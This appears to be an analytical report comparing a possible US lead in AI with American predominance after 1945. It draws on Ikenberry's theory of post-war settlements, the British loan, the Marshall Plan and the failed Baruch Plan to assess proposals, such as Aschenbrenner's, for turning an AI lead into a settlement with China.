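# How an AI lead would differ from American predominance in 1945

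## What is being compared, and what can 1945 show about a lead in AI?

Under several proposals for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a country well ahead of its rivals could use its lead to obtain a lasting international agreement on how states build and use the technology. The natural precedent is the United States after 1945, which came out of the Second World War far stronger than any other country and led the founding of institutions that most rich democracies still belong to. How good a precedent it is depends on how American strength led to agreement and whether a lead in AI could have the same effect.

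Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an explicit version of the proposal in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and thinks that whoever has it first will hold a decisive military advantage. So he wants the United States and its democratic allies to build a "healthy lead" over China, of perhaps two years. Once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win", it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept a non-proliferation regime (limits on who may build such systems) and safety rules. He thinks China would agree because it would know that it could not win. He argues that the United States should want the deal too,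 because a rival that sees itself losing might try to sabotage the American effort while it still could.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty made before that point. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each party would gain enormously by cheating and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few more would have changed nothing. An agreement on superintelligence would lack that margin of safety, so he wants it to rest on one side's superiority. A follower two years behind cannot easily overtake the leader by cheating, but nothing in the arrangement stops the leader from cheating, and the follower has to decide whether to sign anyway.

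Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. Countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, with American military power in the background. But that bargain was mainly with countries that had no bomb. A deal with China would be with the chief competitor, so the wider post-war settlement is a better place to look for a precedent.

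Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper that the maker of the Claude models released in May 2026, makes a similar but more modest claim. It argues that engagement with China on AI safety has the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The paper proposes dialogue with Chinese experts more than a grand bargain, and it rejects the picture of a race with a finish line, which Aschenbrenner's plan seems to need. It gives little argument for the link between a lead and successful engagement. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the conclusion, since it asks for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one, and both measures would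 hold back its Chinese competitors.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) place Aschenbrenner's deal within the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. The paper adds that people who hope to turn such an advantage into a diplomatic agreement generally present this plan as the best thing to aim for in a contest the democracies could lose, without confidently predicting that the democracies will get there first.

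This report compares an AI lead with American predominance in 1945. An AI lead is the margin by which one country's or coalition's best AI systems, and its means of running them, exceed those of its nearest rival. Predominance means that one state's economic and military means far exceed those of any other. A country could have an AI lead without predominance if, for example, it were a year ahead in AI but roughly level with its rival in everything else. Under the proposals, the country or coalition with the AI lead would use it to seek a settlement, which is an agreement among major powers on rules that they intend to last even after the balance of power changes.

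### What the United States held in 1945

After the war, the victors occupied Germany and Japan and oversaw their reconstruction. The United States was also in a different position from the other main victors, Britain and the Soviet Union. *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's (2000) study of how the winners of major wars have built international order, describes a prewar order in ruins, European great powers "beaten down", and an America poised to dominate world politics. Ikenberry writes that no single state had ever emerged so dominant from so consequential a war.

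The United States also had the only atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear technology, dates the first test to July 1945 and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to 6 and 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Britain had started the first concerted bomb programme, but it had more pressing uses for its resources and joined the American project as a junior partner. The Soviet Union had its own programme, which it sped up after Hiroshima.

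Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank (the "Bretton Woods institutions"), the United Nations, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). It also signed a security treaty with Japan and formed other alliances in Asia. These arrangements had very different members. The Soviet Union belonged to the United Nations, while NATO existed largely to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. When scholars call the post-war order a success, they usually mean the tighter set of arrangements among the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

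### How a victor's power becomes agreement

Ikenberry starts from a puzzle. Why would a state at the height of its power accept limits on it, and why would weaker states tie themselves more closely to a country that could dominate them? His answer runs in steps:

1. A major war destroys the old order, both its rules and the distribution of power that held them up.
2. The winner acquires a "windfall" of power. It is suddenly much stronger than the others, at a moment when few settled rules remain.
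3. It can spend the windfall in three ways. It can dominate, winning each dispute by sheer strength. It can abandon the others and go home. Or it can institutionalise, which means turning a temporary advantage into rules and organisations that last.
4. The weaker and defeated states fear domination and abandonment. They will accept institutions that favour the winner if the same institutions protect them from those two outcomes.
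5. To provide that protection, the winner limits its own freedom of action. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

The winner wants institutions because it does not expect its windfall to last. Henry Nau, another political scientist, explains this motive in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book. In Ikenberry's account, the leading state sits "on a declining power base", and institutions let it keep collecting benefits after it has become too weak to extract them. The weaker side's motive is less obvious, as Ikenberry admits. States that expect the leader to decline might do better to hold out and bargain later, but they sign because they want protection now.

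Where the exchange works, strength comes to matter less. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can live with the loss because the winners cannot use one term in office to shut them out for good. Roland (2003), in a review of the book, quotes its claim that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". A decisive strategic advantage would be the opposite case, in which returns to power are as high as they can get.

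How far a winner can go in binding itself depends on two things. The first is the disparity in power. The larger it is, the more the leader can offer in exchange and the more the other states want protection. The second is the type of states involved. Democracies can bind themselves more convincingly because outsiders can watch their decisions being made and have channels for influencing them, and because their commitments to one another are harder to undo.

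Ikenberry applies this to three settlements. In 1815, after the Napoleonic wars, Britain led, but it was dealing with governments that could not make binding promises. A proposed general guarantee of security failed for this reason, and the clearest example was Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was eccentric and highly personal. In 1919 the leading Western powers were mostly democracies, and an institutional bargain was within reach. Ikenberry blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and a clumsy use of American power more than on underlying conditions. In 1945 both variables favored such a bargain. The disparity in power was greater than in either earlier case, and the states at the core of the settlement were democracies or were becoming so under occupation.

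The second variable is unfavourable for an agreement between the United States and China. China is not a democracy, so in this respect the closest of Ikenberry's cases is 1815, when the institutions stayed weak. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend almost entirely on how much disparity an AI lead creates.

### Do institutions bind the strongest state?

Not everyone accepts that strategic restraint works. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that institutions can effectively limit the power of a hegemon (a dominant state). He argued, in a passage Nau quotes in the exchange of letters, that institutions controlled by a strong state can bind the weak but are its instruments, while institutions independent of it have no means of binding it. In Schweller's view,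 America's allies were kept from turning against it after the Cold War by their belief that it meant them no harm, and the institutions were a consequence of that trust.

Glaser (2019) takes the doubt further, arguing that a powerful state may break an agreement when the stakes are high. Doing so harms the state, since others will trust it less and may break rules themselves. But the gains can far outweigh this harm, especially because governments care less about later harm than about present benefits. These are also the cases in which a weak state most needs the promise to be kept. Schweller had pointed to occasions when Washington disregarded its allies, as when it refused to back Britain and France in the Suez crisis and when Richard Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Glaser finds these only partly relevant, because in none of them did an ally need protection from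 America itself. He prefers the case of West Germany. After the war, Britain and France could have tried to contain it within a purely European institution. They judged that this would fail once Germany had recovered, and asked for American power instead.

Glaser argues that weaker states joined because they needed protection against another state, their other options were worse, and America's democracy and long reluctance to involve itself in European security made it look unlikely to exploit them. In bargaining terms, they joined less because of the leader's restraint than because they had a poor fallback, meaning what a party can expect if it refuses an agreement.

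Robert Jervis partly defends institutions in the same exchange of letters. He concedes that they are too weak to stop a major power at the moment of decision, but argues that in the years beforehand they form habits, build up domestic supporters and change what governments are equipped to do. He argues that Germany has no nuclear weapons today in good part because NATO met many of its needs for security and status earlier. Schweller replies that such a claim is very hard to disprove, and he proposes a test. If institutions reshape their members, states should break the rules less often over time, even while the hegemon declines.

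These problems are more serious for an AI settlement than for NATO. Glaser expects binding to fail when the stakes are highest, and Aschenbrenner says the stakes in AI could not be higher. The effects Jervis describes are slow, so they could do little for an agreement that had to hold from its first day. Glaser also points out that the binding argument concerns relations among members of an order. It hardly applies to a rival outside the order, as the Soviet Union was and as China largely is on security. Ikenberry does claim one success with an outside rival. He thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because the West's institutions made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, restraint can reassure an adversary, but in that case it took four decades of institutions.

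### When a difference matters

Most differences between 1945 and the present are irrelevant to the proposal. A difference matters only if it changes a step in the mechanism: how large the windfall looks to others, what the leader gains by restraint, what the weaker side fears, what its fallback is, or whether it can believe the leader's promise.

America's advantage in 1945 lay in industry, money, armed forces and the bomb. An AI lead would lie in software and in compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems and the processing those chips supply. This difference alone would not change Ikenberry's steps, because a weaker state bargains over what the leader could do to it or for it, whether with bombers or data centres.

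It does matter whether the leader's advantage is growing or shrinking. Ikenberry's winner gives up some freedom of action because it expects to be relatively weaker later, whereas holders of the dominance doctrine expect the leader's advantage to grow. As Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. Anthropic likewise expects an advantage in compute to compound into a durable lead. A leader who believed this would have less reason to settle today, since it could demand better terms every month. Holding out for a better deal made sense for a weak state facing a declining hegemon, but it would leave a follower in AI worse off, so the follower would have to sign early or disrupt the leader's programme. If instead the follower can catch up by stealing or copying the leader's methods, as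 *Situational Awareness* warns that China could, the situation is closer to 1945, because the leader has a motive to lock in terms while the follower has a motive to stall. Both sides' incentives therefore depend on how they expect the technology to develop, and they may disagree about that.

### What early nuclear technology adds

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the first years of nuclear technology to compare with AI because governments and the public recognised its power as soon as they learned of it, many people regarded it as a threat to human survival, and the state that held the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The table lists the differences that they said limit the comparison, and describes AI as they saw it in 2021.

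| | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was widely known | International, widely held, more public |
| Economic role | Value unclear, few sites | Already a major technology, in use worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Recognising the danger | Easier | Accident risks subtle, theoretical or fantastic-seeming |
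| Preventing accidents | Probably easier | Harder, because the systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Easier to check from outside; supply chain easier to control | Harder on both counts |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack | No obvious plateau |
| Setting | End of a catastrophic war | No such war |
| Example of harm | Two destroyed cities | Possibly none before attempts at control |
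| Great-power relations | Wartime allies, but with incompatible systems and much more zero-sum interests | Less zero-sum |
| Mutual knowledge | Less in common and less information | More of both |

Several of these differences affect whether a promise would be believed. Verification is the most obvious, since a commitment that nobody can check is worth little. The lack of a plateau may be the most serious. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate can safely stop building more, and its rival can see why it would. If there is no level of AI capability at which stopping is safe, both sides always have a reason to cheat. The difficulty of preventing accidents could make agreement more attractive, because it makes refusal worse for everyone, including the leader, but only to governments that take the danger seriously without having seen it.

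The last two rows favour agreement today, though lists of reasons for pessimism tend to omit them. Washington and Moscow in 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, while the great powers of 2021 shared more interests and had far more information. Some of this has dated. Five years later, Anthropic describes the American and Chinese governments as competing for strategic advantage and cites statements from both capitals. It also reports that Chinese laboratories, which had published many of their models openly, now seem to be keeping the best ones to themselves. Even so, an American negotiator would know much more about China than American negotiators knew about the Soviet Union, which matters because bargains can fail when one side misjudges the other's fallback.

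Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome of the events they study, because this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore look for evidence in how officials formed beliefs and made choices. They also had much less evidence about the Soviet side than about the American side.

The settlement of 1945 calls for the same caution. Ikenberry says that none of his three main cases fully fits his model. The 1945 settlement fits best, but the Cold War reinforced cooperation among the democracies, so it is hard to tell how much of their unity came from institutions and how much from fear of the Soviet Union. Ikenberry treats the survival of those institutions after 1991 as evidence for his argument, while Schweller attributes it to trust in American intentions. All three cases also began with a great war. The end of the Cold War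 comes closest to an exception, because it left the United States further ahead of its rivals without such a war, but by then the institutions had existed for decades. In none of the cases did a state gain its windfall of power from a technology alone and then build a settlement on it. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of June 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but negotiations over it had failed by the end of that year.

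## Whom did American predominance move after 1945, and whom did it not?

After 1945, the United States got very little of what it wanted from the Soviet Union, its only serious rival. Its allies gave it part of what it wanted, later than it had planned and on terms that they helped to write. People who cite 1945 as a precedent often assume that its superior strength achieved more than this. The Soviet record is the most relevant to anyone who hopes to turn an AI lead into a settlement with China. But the allied record matters too, because it shows that American strength gave the United States only limited control even over countries that badly needed its help.

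### The British loan

Britain was America's closest ally and ended the war nearly bankrupt. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who negotiated for it, warned that without American support it would face an "economic Dunkirk". Rosier (2021), in *Debt Diplomacy and Trust*, writes that Keynes feared the Americans would use debt to force "an American conception of the international system" on Europe, and that events proved him right. Keynes nonetheless persuaded the new Labour government to accept the American loan.

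The British had hoped for $5 billion to $6 billion, as a gift or at least free of interest. On 6 December 1945 they signed for a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, repayable in 50 annual instalments. The main condition, published in the UK Government's *Financial Agreement* (1946), was that Britain make sterling convertible for current trade within a year of the loan taking effect. The loan took effect on 15 July 1946, after Congress approved it, so Britain had until July 1947. Many countries, most of them in the Empire and Commonwealth, belonged to a "sterling area" whose members pooled their dollars and restricted spending outside the group. Under the agreement, a member that earned pounds by selling goods would be free to change them into dollars and buy American goods.

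Britain accepted the Bretton Woods agreements along with the loan. The terms were "not ungenerous", according to History of Government's *What's the context* (2020), but ministers found them hard to accept, and Britain made its final payment only in December 2006. So far the case supports using 1945 as a precedent, since a dominant country offered something that a weaker one could not do without, and the weaker one accepted the dominant country's rules.

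When the deadline arrived, holders of pounds rushed to exchange them. Britain suspended convertibility after six weeks, according to Lobster's *John Maynard Keynes and the Anglo-American Special Relationship*, which attributes the failure to a worldwide shortage of dollars. The run used up the whole loan within months, and no other major currency came close to full convertibility until the end of 1958, according to American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank*.

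The United States had been strong enough to extract the promise, but Britain could not keep it. Punishing Britain would have been pointless, since it had run out of dollars and cutting it off would have deepened the ruin the loan was supposed to prevent. Instead, Britain became the largest recipient of aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for European recovery that began in 1948.

### What weakness was worth

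Marshall aid came with more direct means of control. European governments set aside local currency to match the dollars they received, and an American mission in each country supervised how they spent these "counterpart funds". In *The Marshall Plan*, Wall (2009) describes this as an institutionalised American role in the recipients' internal politics and economics.

American predominance may have been hard to use against weak allied governments. An unsigned account reposted by Statehood Hawaii describes American officials pressing France for deflationary policies, then easing off whenever the French government looked likely to fall and make way for a hostile one. The account is weak evidence by itself, but its logic is plausible. France and Italy had strong Communist parties, so a collapse in either country would have been a disaster for Washington too. A government with a terrible alternative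 to a deal is normally in a poor position to bargain, but it can still ask for a lot if its fall would also badly hurt the other side.

The economic historian Alan Milward thought that French ministers knew this, and that their warnings of political collapse were a convenient tactic. He argued more broadly that American control over European recovery was limited, as Lynch and Guirao explain in *The Intellectual Legacy of Alan S. Milward*. In his view, Western Europe was short of dollars in 1947 because it was recovering so vigorously. Governments were investing heavily and letting incomes rise, and much of what they needed could come only from the United States. The result was a payments crisis, which is less serious than an economic collapse and gives the lender less power.

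Milward tested this by asking what would have happened without the aid. He calculated that four of the six countries he examined could have bought the same American machinery and raw materials and still imported more food than in 1947. The other two, France and the Netherlands, would have had to hold food imports at the 1947 level. He concluded that "the post-war European world would have looked much the same without it".

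He also compared what Washington wanted with what it got. It wanted to dismantle the sterling area and draw Britain into an integrated Europe. By the end of 1949 it had to accept that this would not work, and it provided dollars to bring the sterling area into a new European Payments Union. The union's 17 members could discriminate against American exports, which is more or less what the British loan had been meant to stop. Washington also expected Western Europe to integrate through the organisation set up to coordinate the aid. The Europeans instead created the Coal and Steel Community, a tightly regulated market in two industries among six countries, designed in large part around French plans for national recovery.

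The economists De Long and Eichengreen (1991), in *The Marshall Plan*, think Milward goes too far. They agree that the aid was too small to have driven growth through investment, and that Europe had largely finished rebuilding before it arrived. But they argue that the conditions attached to the aid pushed governments to lift controls on prices and trade and to balance their budgets, and that this mattered a great deal. Without the Marshall Plan, they suggest, Europe might have followed Argentina, which was as rich as continental Europe before the war and then stagnated under heavy regulation. They also say that many European governments wanted freer markets anyway and that the aid's political effect is hard to measure. Milward answered that Western Europe went on controlling its trade well into the 1950s.

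The two accounts agree more than they appear to. In both, American pressure worked best on governments that were already inclined to do what the United States wanted, and neither gives reason to think it could dictate to a government with a strong interest in refusing. This also complicates Ikenberry's mechanism, in which the leader chooses to limit itself to win consent, because the United States seems to have made some of its concessions for lack of a better option rather than by choice.

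### London, September 1945

The Soviet Union needed American dollars far less, but it had no atomic bomb. In September 1945 James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. A history of the bomb project by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls the meeting a disaster in that respect. At one tense moment the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". The meeting ended with little progress.

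Molotov's defiance was a policy that Stalin had agreed to. In a cable of 28 September, *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945), Molotov agreed that the meeting should fail rather than end in significant concessions to Byrnes. The Americans wanted at least the appearance of harmony, and he thought the Soviet Union could either deny them that or demand concessions for it, including early American diplomatic relations with Romania and Bulgaria. The United States had the atomic monopoly but wanted an agreement more than the Soviet Union did, and Molotov used that against Byrnes.

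He also had reason to think that waiting would help him. Time's *The Nations*, a report published while the ministers were still meeting, described two "melting assets" on the Western side: the armies, which the American and British publics wanted home, and the secret of the bomb, which nobody could keep forever.

Next, at the end of 1945, the Soviet Union declined to join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, although its delegates had taken part in the 1944 Bretton Woods conference that planned them. Britain accepted the Bretton Woods agreements that December, but it would have lost a loan by refusing, and the Soviet Union had no such loan at stake. Washington had already cut off Lend-Lease, its wartime programme of supplies to allies, and Zaidi and Dafoe report some signs that this hardened Soviet attitudes.

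Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes had taken a hard line on the bomb, but came round to international control once he realised from the London negotiations that the bomb was not helping him. So Washington began offering to share control of atomic energy after it had gained nothing from simply possessing the bomb.

At first this went well. In Moscow in December 1945, Byrnes had "no trouble" getting agreement on a United Nations commission to study the problem, according to Time's *International Safety in a Package*. But the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows him making an important concession, accepting a Soviet request that the commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. And the ministers had agreed only to set up a body that would make suggestions.

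### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal to that commission began as a State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written largely by a group of consultants around the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors could never catch every violation if states kept their own bomb-making industries. So they proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages.

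Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the plan, made it tougher on violators and more favorable to private industry. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with his own proposal.

| | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons, and the destruction of all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking force |
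| When America gives up its bombs | In the last stage | At the start |
| Who is in charge | An international authority that manages dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two committees under the Security Council |
| Penalty for cheating | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws lay down |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

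Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and facilities while the United States kept its bombs and continued making more. If the United States then withdrew, it would keep what it had learned, including the locations of Soviet targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's sequence would have required the United States to destroy its only atomic advantage at the outset, while the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have given up nothing visible.

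Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, objected to Baruch's sequence at the time. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining, which were that the Americans did not know how far its science had progressed or what uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet Baruch was asking the Soviets to disclose both pieces of information before the Americans decided whether to continue.

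Much of the public argument was about the veto instead. Baruch insisted on abolishing it and Gromyko on keeping it. It was nearly irrelevant because, as Wallace and others said, if a country broke the treaty, the rest would be free to act, even by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much at home that he had little room to compromise.

The final vote came in December 1946. Ten members were in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone took as an effective veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan:

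- Any sequence of stages favoured one side, and the two disagreed about how much each stage was worth.
- Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and, as Stalin saw it, threatened his regime.
- Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.
- Many American officials supported control weakly or opposed it, because they expected to stay ahead and thought the bomb useful.
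- The two countries were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and American officials were also learning about Soviet atomic spying.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list changes that might have made agreement possible, all of them unlikely. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, or the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior place in the world. The United States might have halted the Soviet programme by force. The two countries might also have been equal in both conventional and nuclear arms, making a symmetrical bargain easier to find. This last possibility is a problem for anyone who expects a lead to produce a settlement. On their account, either equality or enough superiority to coerce the Soviet Union might have helped, but the United States had a lead somewhere between the two.

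The last Soviet refusal was of Marshall aid. The Soviet Union had already rejected the offer when European governments met in Paris in July 1947 to plan how to use the money, and it kept the countries of Eastern Europe out as well. Soviet leaders described the programme as American imperialism, a way to secure markets and keep capitalism alive in Western Europe. This refusal is weaker evidence than the others that American leverage failed, because it is not clear that Washington wanted the Soviet Union to accept. Milward thought that Marshall's offer was a product of the Cold War, and that the State Department presented Europe's troubles as an economic crisis so that Congress would pay for containing communism.

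### Why the monopoly achieved so little

The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949. One common explanation for why the United States gained so little from the monopoly is that the country had very few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe give figures of around 7 in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 during 1949. The bombs were also difficult to assemble and deliver.

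But the small stockpile cannot explain much about the diplomacy of 1945 and 1946, because the people conducting it did not know how small it was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs. Truman had no clear idea of the number that year, and was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947. The figure was among the secrets that American officials feared giving away in negotiations. The shortage limited what the United States could have done in a war, but it does not explain why Molotov was so hard to impress.

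Stalin does not seem to have feared the American bomb much. He thought that he could catch up, or make up for it with larger conventional forces. The Red Army had shrunk from 500 divisions to 175 after the war, but the remaining divisions had more firepower and mobility. Against them the Western countries had 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 in the rest of Western Europe, not counting Britain. American intelligence advised in November 1945 that in a European war the Soviets would greatly outnumber the United States, Britain and France combined. Soviet troops could threaten the countries that the United States was trying to protect, even though American bombers could reach Soviet cities.

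American opinion made the threat weaker still. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and Truman gave way to the pressure. The Soviet Union had been an ally until a few months earlier, so an open act of aggression against it would have been unpopular with voters, and some officials thought it would violate American principles. Molotov could joke about Byrnes having an atomic bomb in his pocket because he did not expect Byrnes to use it.

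Some people did want to use American predominance, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States bomb its atomic facilities. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, wanted America to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A member of one of his audiences remembered him going further and arguing that the two superpowers would fight sooner or later, so it would be better for America to strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

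The government did not follow this advice, for several reasons besides public opinion. American planners had poor intelligence about where to strike, and Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that such a war would have caused millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies and tens of thousands of American combat deaths. Many officials also worried less about the Soviet bomb than about Soviet expansion, which they thought diplomacy, alliances and Marshall aid could contain.

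Overconfidence also played a part. The United States felt least need to attack in the years when it could have done so most safely. One set of war plans assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Talk of preventive war became respectable in Congress only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

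### The nearest precedent

The Baruch Plan is therefore the nearest precedent for a settlement with the chief rival over a dangerous new technology. Bretton Woods is a precedent for an easier agreement, among friendly countries of which the most important was short of cash. In one respect the Baruch Plan offered the rival more than Aschenbrenner's proposal does. The United States promised to give up its bombs eventually, whereas Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits while America kept its lead.

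Defenders of such proposals can fairly reply that nobody ever made Stalin a proper offer, so his refusal does not prove that a good one would have failed. There is plenty of evidence that the offer was bad. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, and he rewrote a carefully prepared plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda from the start.

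Even a better offer would have needed Stalin's agreement, though. The Acheson-Lilienthal version was sincere and much more careful, but it too left the handover of the bombs until last and did not say when America would stop making them. Better drafting could not have removed the conflict between inspection and security either. Historians also think the Gromyko Plan was propaganda, perhaps with some hope of learning about the American programme, so there is little sign that the Soviet government was waiting for fairer terms.

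The offer was poor because American officials believed they would hold the monopoly for years and could win any race that followed, so they saw little reason to give up much. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, even thought for a time that the Soviet Union might liberalise its internal rule in exchange for atomic information. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if it required no substantial American compromise, and they dropped the idea of international control when they could not get such a deal. An AI leader could make the same mistake, especially if it believed its lead was large.

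## What changes when the rival has not been devastated by war?

Nearly every government that dealt with the United States after 1945 had just come through a ruinous war. An AI settlement would most need the signature of China, which has had decades of peace. China has also grown much richer, partly by trading with the United States, which would be asking it to sign.

### What the war did to other countries

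The Soviet Union had 26.6 million more deaths during the war than it would have had in peacetime, according to Harrison's lecture *World War II* (2019). The table gives his figures for the major powers' losses as a share of what they had before the war.

| | Human assets | Physical assets |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 18–19% | 25% of national wealth |
| Germany | 9% | 17% of industrial plant (western Germany only) |
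| Japan | 6% | 25% of national wealth, 34% of industrial plant |
| Italy | 1% | 10% of industrial plant |
| Britain | 1% | 5% of national wealth |
| United States | 1% | 0% |

This damage made it hard to refuse American terms. Western Europe needed food and machinery that it could buy only with dollars, and it had hardly any. It also wanted protection from the Soviet army. Japan had lost its colonies, its merchant ships and the food and fuel it used to import. Germany and Japan could not refuse at all while foreign armies occupied them. Ikenberry notes that peace settlements had grown more and more intrusive since the seventeenth century, and that these two occupations took the trend furthest.

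The war also discredited the arrangements that a reluctant government might otherwise have gone back to. The League of Nations had failed to keep the peace. In the 1930s governments had raised tariffs and devalued their currencies at one another's expense, and the planners at Bretton Woods had those failures in mind. Ikenberry's mechanism depends on this gap in the rules as well as a strong leader. An AI lead would not remove any existing rules. China could turn down a new agreement and still trade under the current rules and keep its permanent seat and veto in the United Nations Security Council.

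Even after 1945, American leverage did not last long. Most of the devastated economies regained their pre-war output within five years, according to VoxEU. Harrison puts the average recovery at 4.4 years for the European countries that lost the war and 1.5 years for those that won, measured by output per head. The United States had to get its rules accepted while other countries still needed its help.

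### How a better fallback raises the price

In a simple model, a state accepts an offer only if the offer is worth at least as much as its fallback, which is what it expects if it refuses. For a state that is behind in a contest, the fallback depends on how well off it would be if it stayed behind (*L*), how well off it would be if it caught up (*W*), and its own estimate of the chance of catching up (*p*).

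Minimum acceptable offer = *L* + *p* × (*W* − *L*)

Suppose we score outcomes for a government, using invented numbers, from 0 (collapse or foreign domination) to 100 (everything it could want). A ruined state that refuses can expect hunger and insecurity, worth 10, and has no hope of catching up. An intact state that refuses can still feed and defend itself, so its outcome is worth 40 if it stays behind and 80 if it catches up.

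| | Value of staying behind | Chance of catching up | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined state | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Intact state with no hope of catching up | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Intact state with some hope | 40 | 30% | 52 |
| Intact state that expects to be dominated if it stays behind | 10 | 30% | 31 |

In this example, the concessions needed for agreement rise from 10 points to 52, with 30 points of the increase due to the rival being intact and 12 to its hope of catching up. A leader able to concede at most 45 points would reach a deal with a ruined state but not with an intact one that hopes to catch up.

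The two sides may also disagree about *p*. If the leader thinks the rival has only a 5 per cent chance of catching up, it will consider an offer of 42 generous, but a rival that puts its chances at 30 per cent will turn it down.

The last row of the table is the situation that Aschenbrenner is counting on. If China believed that falling behind meant domination, its fallback would be much worse, even though it had not been bombed. Fear of future ruin would give it some of the same reason to accept a deal that actual ruin gave countries in 1945. But fear is less reliable, because a government can see that its population is hungry, while it may not believe a forecast of how powerful a future AI system will be. A state that does believe the forecast still has its army, industry and spies, and may decide to use them. Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 when they thought their prospects under American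 pressure were dreadful.

### China in 2026

China's industry is enormous. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts Chinese installations of industrial robots at more than 295,000, against 34,200 in the United States. Electricity also seems plentiful. David Fishman, an energy analyst cited in the same article, says that China adds more electricity demand each year than Germany consumes in total, and that its reserve margin, the spare generating capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80 per cent. These are one analyst's figures, but in the United States, by contrast, Goldman Sachs expects the ageing grid to hold back the growth of AI.

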